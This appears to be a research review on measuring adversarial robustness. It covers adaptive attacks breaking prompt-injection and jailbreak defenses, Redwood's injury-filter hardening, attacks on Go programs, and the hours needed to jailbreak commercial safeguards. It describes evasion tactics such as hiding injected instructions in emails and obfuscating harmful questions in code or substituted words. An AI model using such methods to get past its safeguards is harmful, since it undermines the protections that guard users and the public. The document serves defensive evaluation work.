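The failure can be sudden. In a training run on small colour photographs described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against FGSM jumped around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack dropped sharply. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same reversal, measured with fifty-step PGD, around pass 30 for plain FGSM training and around pass 180 for a modified version. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter,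 2020) describes failed runs in which accuracy against PGD fell to 0% on the training images.

FGSM and PGD differ in strength, so the gap between their results is not an inflation factor. But PGD did not get stronger during these runs, so its sudden success must have come from the training. In the three-family example, the patches helped a little against team B. Here, further tuning destroyed protection the network already had while raising its accuracy against FGSM, the development attack, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have chosen the broken version.

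Running a second attack reveals the problem with little extra computation. Wong and colleagues partly rescued some of the failing runs by checking accuracy against PGD on a small batch of images and stopping training when it dropped. Athalye and colleagues note that PGD should do at least as well as a one-step attack, so a test in which the one-step attack does better has probably gone wrong.

Training on PGD itself worked much better. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered colour photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, 45.8% under a twenty-step version and 46.8% under a different attack. They had some reason to expect this consistency, because PGD ended at nearly the same level of error when they started it from 100,000 random points around an image. This suggests that attackers who use gradients would have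 trouble finding anything much worse. Training against one attack can therefore give real protection if that attack finds nearly the worst change an attacker is allowed to make.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers have no attack on language models as dependable as PGD is on images. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so gradients help much less. Many developers instead test their defenses on saved collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some guard against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The study, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, appeared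 at USENIX Security 2026.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, and the second was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to beat each defense. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attempts and used a language model to vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed for $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers used only the attackers they expected to do best.

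Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI agents. The search program succeeded against it 96% of the time. Spotlighting sets trusted and untrusted text apart with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. A filter called PIGuard held up better, but the search program still succeeded 71% of the time.

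These figures depend a good deal on the underlying model. The table gives some of the search program's results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Model | Added defense | Static success | Search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
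| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
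| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The 1% success rate for static attacks against Spotlighting was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted those attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly reduced even the static attacks' success rate. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this.

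The static rate also says little about which defenses are harder to break. GPT-5 Mini scores zero without any added defense, so the static test can't show whether adding one helps. PIGuard and MELON both score zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search needed more than twice as many queries against PIGuard, and it failed more often. (MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless request and looks for actions that appear in both runs.)

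On 29 scenarios that both human participants and the search program had attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The group's 100% success rate is closer to Schechter's minimum over all attackers, and the individual rates are closer to what a typical skilled person can do.

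### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the size of the difference varies widely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defenses on two smaller models. For each defense, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the first model and by 11.5 percentage points on the second. Some of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the static attacks on all 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 that they had picked as vulnerable.

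Jain, Hartmann and Li avoided that problem in *Adaptive Adversaries* by keeping the scenarios, attackers and target models the same. The success rate was between 0% and 1% on the attacker's first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over fifteen rounds in which the attacker could see the earlier responses. But an attacker who learned nothing and had an independent 1% chance in each round would still succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14% of the time. The increase may therefore come as much from repeated attempts as from adaptation. In either case, the first-attempt success rate was a poor guide to the risk.

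The same study has some of the missing data on whether different attackers find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models and got up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best model found alone. The ratio would have been 1 with complete overlap and 3 if the attackers were equally productive and had no overlap. This supports the assumption that teams A and B have different habits, at least for automated attackers.

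A static test can rank two defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, by training a separate attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in the static tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% of the time against ACT.

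Some defenses still stop most adaptive attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defense stopped 94% of injected instructions in a static suite and 87% under adaptive attack. The attacker's success rate roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%, but stayed low. The defense's designers ran the adaptive test themselves, as the developers of the thirteen broken image defenses had done. A defense proposed by He and colleagues kept the success rates of six adaptive attacks below 10%, and they too chose the attacks.

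*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets placed in a model's instructions. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One that used ordinary code to check each answer before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 adaptive attacks. If those attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule of three would put the mean number of attempts this attacker needs to cause a leak at 5,000 or more. This result may not carry over to misuse, because code can look for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise harmful advice about chemistry.

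### Where the inference fails

A developer who infers that a defense is expensive to break because it survived a suite is relying on an argument like this:

1. None of the attacks in the suite works.
2. The suite is a fair sample of what attackers would try.
3. An attacker's next attempt is therefore unlikely to work.
4. The attacker will need many attempts, and many attempts are expensive.

The argument is sound through the third step if the second premise holds. If 500 attacks drawn at random from what attackers would try all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success on the next attempt below about 0.6%, so the attacker needs at least 167 attempts on average. Without that premise, the 500 failures show only that the attack families in the suite contribute little to *R*, the total rate in the waiting-time model, which also includes every family the suite leaves out.

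The second premise fails for two reasons. The first is that defenses are tuned against known attacks. RPO, another of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, optimizes a protective prompt against earlier attacks. According to He and colleagues, defenses based on training build their examples from a handful of handwritten templates and generalize poorly outside them. Testing such a defense on similar attacks measures how well it learned its training material.

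The other reason applies even if the developer has never seen the suite. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt after seeing the last one fail, so the attempts depend on the defense, and nobody can draw a fair sample of them before the defense exists. For example, adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign cut the static success rate from 5% to 1%, but the search program needed a median of 37 queries both before and after the change.

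Replacing the fixed suite with an adaptive attacker helps only if the attacker can make progress. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, reports a trial of a program that improves its attacks by trial and error. Against most of the models and defenses in the trial, the program never found a successful attack to build on. *RAISED* claims protection only against static attacks, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", although a developer could easily have reported the result as strong resistance. Carlini and Wagner's work on the randomised detector supports this caution, because their first attack failed but a small change made it succeed.

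The fourth step can fail separately. A hundred attempts take a person a lot of work, but a program can make them very cheaply.

### What a break implies about cost

All this evidence shows that defenses can be broken, not that they are easy to break. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and they state that they were studying whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computation. They consider a defense that takes ten seconds to attack no more robust than one that takes one second.

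That standard comes from cryptography, where a good cipher would take longer to break than any attacker could spend on it. Nasr and colleagues therefore don't count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. But for a developer who only wants attacks to cost more than they are worth, a tenfold increase in cost could be very valuable, so a defense can fail in these studies and still be worth having. An attack success rate of 95% doesn't show whether the attackers needed an afternoon or three months.

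A break sets an upper limit on the cost, as in the forty-hour example, but the limit has to include the time the attackers spent designing the attack. It may be far above the true cost, because researchers who want a convincing result have little reason to stop at the lowest-cost attack that works. It may also be hard to calculate. Nasr and colleagues, for example, count queries to the target but don't estimate their own working time.

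The query counts from Nasr and colleagues suggest that some of the breaks took little effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14. Designing the attacks also took little work per defense, because Nasr and colleagues used one search program with the same settings throughout AgentDojo. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated and had to be tuned by hand for each defense. The newer search program weakens that conclusion, although human participants found breaks that it missed.

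PIGuard appears to have increased the attacker's effort by more. The search's median query count rose from 13 to 46, and the search failed in 29% of scenarios. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The medians understate the number of queries an attack needs wherever the search often failed. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median is 73.5 queries over the 47% of scenarios in which the search succeeded. Since the search failed after 800 queries in more than half of the scenarios, the median over all of them must be above 800. This overall median is more relevant to an attacker who needs one particular attack to work, while the easy scenarios matter more if any success will do.

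The human competition gives another rough measure. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it, about a 28-fold difference. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it, so the defense gave no visible protection. These rates are crude because they cover a single task, mix experts with beginners, and include submissions people made after their first success, since the contest paid for the shortest successful attack. MELON counts as broken on both models, but it seems to have made an attacker's work much harder on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

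When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they gave their search program the filter's confidence score after every attempt. An outsider attacking a commercial product might not get that score, so breaking a deployed classifier may take more queries than it did in their tests, and deployed classifiers need to be tested separately.

None of these studies provides enough data to calculate an inflation factor. That would require knowing how much effort the development team needed to break the same version of the defense, but the original papers mostly reported success rates on fixed attacks. For MetaSecAlign, the developers reported a 2% success rate and the search program's figure is 37 queries, but a success rate can't be converted into a number of queries.

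## Two experiments that measured attack cost after adversarial training

Two research groups have hardened a system by adversarial training and then measured how much effort it took to break it again. In 2022, Redwood Research hardened a filter for violent stories and measured how many minutes contractors needed to break it. They took twice as long to break the hardened filter as the original. In 2024, FAR.AI hardened programs that play the board game Go and measured how many days of computing time it took to break them. A hardened program learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but it lost four in five games to an attacker that wasn't used in its training.

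### Redwood's story filter

Ziegler and colleagues built a filter that reads three sentences of fan fiction and a proposed fourth, and scores how likely the fourth is to introduce an injury. It rejects anything that scores above about 0.2%. This limit is so strict that the filter also rejects about a quarter of harmless sentences. An attack succeeds if the fourth sentence introduces an injury and still scores below the limit.

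Ordinary testing could not show whether adversarial training had helped. Among 100,000 fresh samples, 2,447 contained injuries. The original filter and the filter trained for all three rounds each missed two of these. The time contractors needed to find a new failure was far more informative.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the original version with the versions from after each round, four in all. Over 14 days of testing, each contractor worked through the versions in random order, with a new one each day. Contractors did not know which version they had, and the researchers rescaled the scores so the limit always looked the same. Other contractors then checked that the successful sentences really described injuries. The time per success is the T/n estimate from the waiting-time model.

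This design solves a problem with the usual patch-and-retest loop, in which the red team gains experience while the defense changes. Redwood's contractors attacked all four versions, old and new, during the same two weeks, so any general skill they gained helped them against every version.

The table gives the mean minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals. The search tool suggests word substitutions and highlights the words that most affect the score.

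| Filter | With the search tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 (12 to 14) | 20 (16 to 24) |
| After three rounds | 26 (24 to 29) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The times without the tool come from a smaller experiment, so their intervals are wider. Without the tool, training raised the time 2.2-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

Both columns report results for attack styles that the filter had trained on. The contractors wrote new sentences for their final attacks, but nobody used a new method. Redwood therefore measured only the development team's cost, which is one of the two costs in the inflation factor.

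The results do put a rough ceiling of about two on that factor, assuming that a fresh team would have matched the contractors on the original filter and that the training did not make the filter easier for that team to break. The factor would be about two if the training had helped only against the contractors' methods, and one if it had helped equally against all methods.

There is some evidence that the protection did generalize. The version from after the second round had not been trained on any attacks written with the tool, yet contractors using the tool took longer to break it than to break the original. Training on handwritten attacks and their paraphrases had helped against a later method, although the methods were closely related, since contractors wrote the attacks in both cases.

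Other results suggest that the training missed many weaknesses. The attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start, like family 3 in the three-family example. The researchers also tried the tool themselves and found more serious failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

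The contractors' successes tended to be borderline, especially against the hardened versions. In the worst of ten examples against the original filter, one character tells another that his injured hand is the only one he has. In the worst of ten against the final filter, a girl who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. A researcher rated the examples without knowing which version each had beaten, and rated those that beat the later versions as less serious. The doubling may therefore understate how much harder it became for contractors to find a serious failure. How long the researchers would have needed on average is unknown.

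Daniel Ziegler, the first author, published a more critical assessment that September. Writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he regretted the positive tone of the team's first announcement. A colleague using the tool had since taken about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. (With only one find, the true mean could be anywhere from 11 minutes to about 26 hours.)

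He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise "telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks, without necessarily becoming more robust to other attacks. If so, the inflation factor would be close to its ceiling of two. He calls this informed speculation, and the team never tested it with an outside group.

Many contractors found a few simple tactics and kept repeating them. The team retrained the filter only once while collecting attacks written with the tool, so contractors had little reason to try anything else. dmz recommends retraining much more often, to force attackers to try a wider range of tactics. That would probably produce a better filter, but it would also make the contractors' final time a worse guide to how long other attackers would need.

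### A Go program and its retrained attacker

FAR.AI's experiments with Go programs came closer to testing a defense with a fresh team. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, plays far better than any human. In 2023, several of the researchers who later ran these experiments helped train a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can easily beat that program.

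The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would capture the small group first, but KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could remove this weakness.

They define a program's robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games against it. Like Schechter's Cost To Break, this is a minimum over all methods, and they point out that an experiment can generally establish only an upper bound. They measure computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of running a V100 graphics processor.

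The results also depend on how far ahead KataGo looks before each move. It searches a tree of possible continuations, and each pass through the tree is called a visit. More visits mean a deeper search and usually a better move. The hardened KataGo from December 2023 is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adversarial training by starting a small share of practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions based on the attack. A hardened version never lost to the original, unchanged attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the hardened program, using 8% as much computation as the defense had. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy.

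The contest continued for more than a year. The table shows the best ring attacker trained specifically against each version of KataGo, and how much additional training it needed after starting from an earlier attacker.

| Version of KataGo | Extra training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 2,223, from scratch | 97% |
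| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% |

For the May 2024 version, the developer added positions from attacks on the December version to the training. The December attacker's win rate then fell from 65% to 3%, so retesting with that attacker alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. But a new variant of the attacker, with only 293 GPU-days of extra training, won 75% of games.

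Here the returning team's costs fell from one version to the next because each attacker could build on an earlier one, so the patches would not have inflated an estimate based on these costs. Chance may explain part of the fall, though. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker trained slowly because its training schedule was long and it happened to settle on a strategy that was hard to improve.

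The amount of computation attributed to the last attack also depends on whether one counts the training inherited from earlier attackers. The extra 293 GPU-days are 0.7% of the computation that went into the May 2024 program. Including all the inherited training raises the share to about 9%. The smaller figure is the relevant one if attackers share their work.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They trained a new attacker from an early version of the original attacker, before it had learned the ring attack, so that it would explore more widely. The new attacker learned to make KataGo needlessly give up two stones in positions where a rule then forbids the recapture that KataGo's move depended on. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search. KataGo's developer later found that older versions misjudged the same positions, so the weakness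 had probably existed for some time.

### Nine rounds and two newcomers

For their second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran the patch-and-retest loop, starting from the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off. It played about a fifth of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to maintain its normal play. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo until it won most games or used up its budget.

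After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the program's own training. The attackers' total includes a final attacker that the program never trained against.

Several rounds of the loop also made the program look harder to beat than it was. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker made little progress once the program had 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped there could have reported that an experienced attacker had failed. But the ninth attacker later beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck on poor strategies. Two of them also had only about 300 GPU-days of training, compared with 1,005 for the ninth.

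Tseng and colleagues trained two validation attackers to test the final program against opponents it had never faced in training. These attackers therefore meet the definition of a held-out red team. They also had no access to the program's eight intermediate versions, which the development attacker had used to work up to the final one.

The new attackers were still similar to the development attacker. All of them used the same training algorithm, and both new attackers started from versions of the original. An unrelated group might have found weaknesses that this algorithm tends to miss. If even such similar attackers can break the program with little effort, that is strong evidence against it, but their failure would be much weaker evidence that it can resist attackers in general.

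The first validation attacker is called atari-adversary because it leaves many stones in "atari", where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the 28,296 used to train the program. Most of the program's total, however, was spent learning to play Go before the hardening began. The nine-round hardening and the original attacker it started from took about 6,600 GPU-days, and training atari-adversary took about a fifth of that.

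This attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended program. So at that level of search, nine rounds of hardening had not increased the compute this new attacker needed to break the program. The comparison rests on one training run against each program, so it could have missed a small increase.

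The second, stall-adversary, began its games by passing. Its training started from the finished original attacker and took another 211 GPU-days, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits. The attackers used 600 visits of their own per move. Both still won more than half of their games with only 64 visits, so they did not win simply by searching more.

Deeper search protected against the new attackers. At 4,096 visits, atari-adversary won 4% of games and stall-adversary 5%, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program at that depth. Training had also stalled for both new attackers.

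But the development attacker, the ninth, did far better at this depth. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 42% at 65,536. A developer who had relied on the new attackers alone would have thought the program much safer than it was. The ninth attacker had a larger training budget, 7,337 GPU-days in all, and had trained against gradually harder opponents. Tseng and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

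They also warn that the new attackers' lack of progress may not be permanent. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

Whether the hardening inflated the cost estimate therefore depends on which estimate the developer would have reported. Replaying the earlier attackers would have been badly misleading, since they won a few percent of games while the new attackers won 81% and 91%. An estimate based on further training of the development attacker would have been much closer. Its last round took 1,005 GPU-days, compared with 1,237 for atari-adversary, not counting training before its starting point, and 211 for stall-adversary. The resulting ratios, about 0.8 and 4.8, are not true inflation factors, because the ninth attacker trained until it could also beat deeper search. At 4,096 visits, the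 new attackers never reached a comparable win rate, so the published results give no sign of inflation at that search depth.

### New versions of an old attack

All the attackers in the nine-round loop captured rings, and so did both newcomers. Their attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of the stones inside it. A human who knows how to stop one version can stop the others, but the program learned to stop the versions it had faced and kept losing to new ones. Of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues report, only the one with the two gifted stones was clearly different.

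The three-family example assumes that a patch closes a whole attack family. A cost-to-break estimate should therefore count each group of variants that one patch would block as a separate family, even if people see several groups as the same trick. A fresh attacker may then need only a small change to an old idea, and there can be very many such changes.

Tseng and colleagues found the same blind spot in a program they trained from scratch using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect the blind spot arises because these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which share their mistakes.

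### Comparing the two designs

The story-filter experiment had better controls for the attackers' skill, while the Go experiment had a better test of unfamiliar attacks.

| | Story filter | Nine-round Go program |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the final test | Contractors using familiar methods | Newly trained programs, plus the development attacker |
| What the defense had not seen | The wording of the new attacks | Any games by the new attackers |
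| What the attackers did not know | Which version they faced | The intermediate versions |
| Unit of cost | Minutes of work per success | GPU-days to train an attacker |
| Change from the undefended version | Time doubled | No clear rise at 256 visits, large rise at 4,096 |

The two figures also measure different things. Redwood's 26 minutes is the time contractors needed for each new failure. A Go attacker only has to be trained once, and can then play any number of games with little extra effort. In that respect it resembles a universal jailbreak.

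The compute used to train an attacking program can also be a poor guide to what a person needs, since someone who has seen a successful attack may be able to repeat it without training anything. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the FAR.AI team, studied the attackers' games and tried to copy their strategies by hand. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, one variant took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and another worked on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

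### Does Go carry over to language models?

Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. Go has a small set of legal moves, while a chatbot has to handle almost any text. Go programs are much better at their task than any human. Making them harder to exploit doesn't conflict with their aim of winning, while a chatbot that refuses more requests may become less useful. The defenders in Go also knew exactly which weakness they were trying to remove.

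There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. The Go attackers could play as often as they liked against a frozen copy of their target, query its network directly, and get a clear result from every game. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for repeated attacks, close accounts, and change its defense while attacks continue. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still learning. A language model might also generalize better from a few examples of an attack than KataGo did, particularly if KataGo's blind spot comes from playing against itself.

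The percentages certainly don't carry over from Go to language models, so an attacker's cost as a share of the defender's training cost is of little use for comparing the two. If a language model cost $100 million to train, 5% of that would be $5 million, which few attackers could afford. But the search program that Nasr and colleagues used typically broke MetaSecAlign within a few dozen queries.

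Similar experiments since then have produced some of the same patterns. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. After adversarial training, the original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak spot, which now accounted for most successful attacks. Successful attacks on the old spot had fallen by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. This is closer to the three-family example than the Go results are, because adversarial training largely closed the known weakness and the new attacker exploited a different one.

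For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender resisted established adaptive attacks better than models trained by other methods, so its protection extended beyond the attacker it was trained against. But its advantage was largest against attacks written in readable language, the main target of the training, and smaller against an attack that computes its text from the model's gradients. We would expect this pattern if training helps against all attackers, but most against those that resemble the one used in training.

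*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections until they get past a given defense, makes a more pessimistic argument. If a developer trains a detector on the benchmark's attacks, the attacker can run the same search against the new detector. The defenses that held up best in its tests restricted where an AI agent could get the details for an action, such as the account number for a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Such a restriction doesn't depend on having seen the attacker's wording before, so rephrasing the attack helps much less.

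OpenAI has instead tried to make the attacker used in training more varied and much stronger. *GPT-Red* warns that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited set of examples. Its attacker therefore trains against a diverse population of defenders that learn at the same time, whereas each round of the Go loop used one attacker and one program. Tseng and colleagues had suggested larger collections of attacks and training methods that maintain several strategies. OpenAI has used successive versions of its attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2. It also uses the attacker to measure these models' robustness on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test. When the same attacker both trains and tests a model, a fall in its success rate is as ambiguous as the doubled time in Redwood's experiment.

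## Published hours and dollars for breaking deployed AI safeguards

Several organisations have published how many hours or dollars it took them to break the safeguards on commercial AI models. To judge whether tuning inflated such a figure, a reader needs to know who the attackers were, whether the developer had used their earlier findings to tune the defense, and what a new attacker found later. Published accounts usually describe the attackers and sometimes what the developer did with their findings, but comparable results from a new attacker are much rarer.

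### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert from the Institute's red team needed ten minutes to develop a working universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

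The two times cover different work. On the first model, the expert used a public attack that, according to Davies, the team already knew, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing that attack. On the second model, the expert had to develop a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. If inventing an attack on the first model would have taken the expert five hours, the second model would be only about 1.4 times as hard to break from scratch, and the rest of the increase would come from blocking one well-known attack. Blocking it still helps, because it stops attackers who can only copy public jailbreaks. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

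Both times are also single observations. If both searches had followed the waiting-time model, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600, which barely excludes a ratio of 1, or no change.

The AI Security Institute's team also helps repair the defenses it tests, according to Davies's account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute mentions dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity testing with the two companies. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic changed the system's architecture and filters in response.

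If the second model came from one of these companies, its developer may already have blocked the team's best ideas, and the seven hours would be a returning team's time. A fresh team of similar skill might have needed less time, or more because it lacked the returning team's experience. Without a fresh team's time on the same model, we can't tell whether the seven-hour figure is inflated, or by how much.

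The Institute's other timings vary almost as much between models of the same period. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 30 minutes on one recent model and five hours on another recent model from a different company. On one model, the team needed five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. The Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defenses. But a company that puts in a lot of effort may also work more closely with outside testers, so its long break times could come from real hardening, from tuning against those testers, or both.

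The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a later figure of about six hours for Davies's team to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team had tested earlier OpenAI models, so here it was clearly a returning team. According to Burges Salmon, however, that earlier work concerned biosecurity, and the resulting patches may have done little to stop attacks on requests about hacking. The six hours also can't be compared with the earlier seven, because both the model and the type of request were different.

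### Anthropic's paid attackers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report to people testing its classifiers. From 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

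Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though the result would have been equally useful to a real attacker.

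Tuning is unlikely to have inflated this figure, because the participants attacked a prototype before Anthropic could use their findings to improve it. The program was also fairly close to Schechter's open reward, since it drew on many people with different habits. The mean time for this group to find a universal jailbreak was at least about 1,570 hours by the T/3 rule. However, that figure pools the hours of active participants who averaged about 26 hours each, and sixty people working 26 hours each may not find what one expert would find in 1,570.

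The more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it on saved attacks instead of having the participants try to break it. The thousands of hours were therefore spent on the prototype, which was too strict to sell.

Anthropic later ran the same kind of program on four more practical versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "high-risk" if it gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight questions. The last column counts attacks that reached that level of detail on all eight.

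| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last-generation system uses one filter for questions and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the model replace chemical names with harmless words. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. The two-stage version saves money by sending only suspicious conversations to its more expensive filter. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity.

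The four universal jailbreaks against the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each to find, while 4,720 hours of testing on the prototype had produced none. Part of this drop, perhaps most of it, came from making the filters practical to use rather than from inflation in the prototype's figure. The two systems were very different. Anthropic had set the newer filters to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations and had built them from smaller models.

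The 27 hours also leave out the time spent by everybody who found nothing. For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues report that the person who found the one high-risk attack took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736. The 30 hours show only that one person could do it in that time. The total, which is 58 times as large, is the *T* in T/n, and with a single find it gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

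So few finds also make it hard to rank the versions. If the production version were as weak as the last-generation system, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. There is better evidence that the three later versions, taken together, are harder to break than the last-generation system. They had eight finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the last-generation rate, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 4% of the time.

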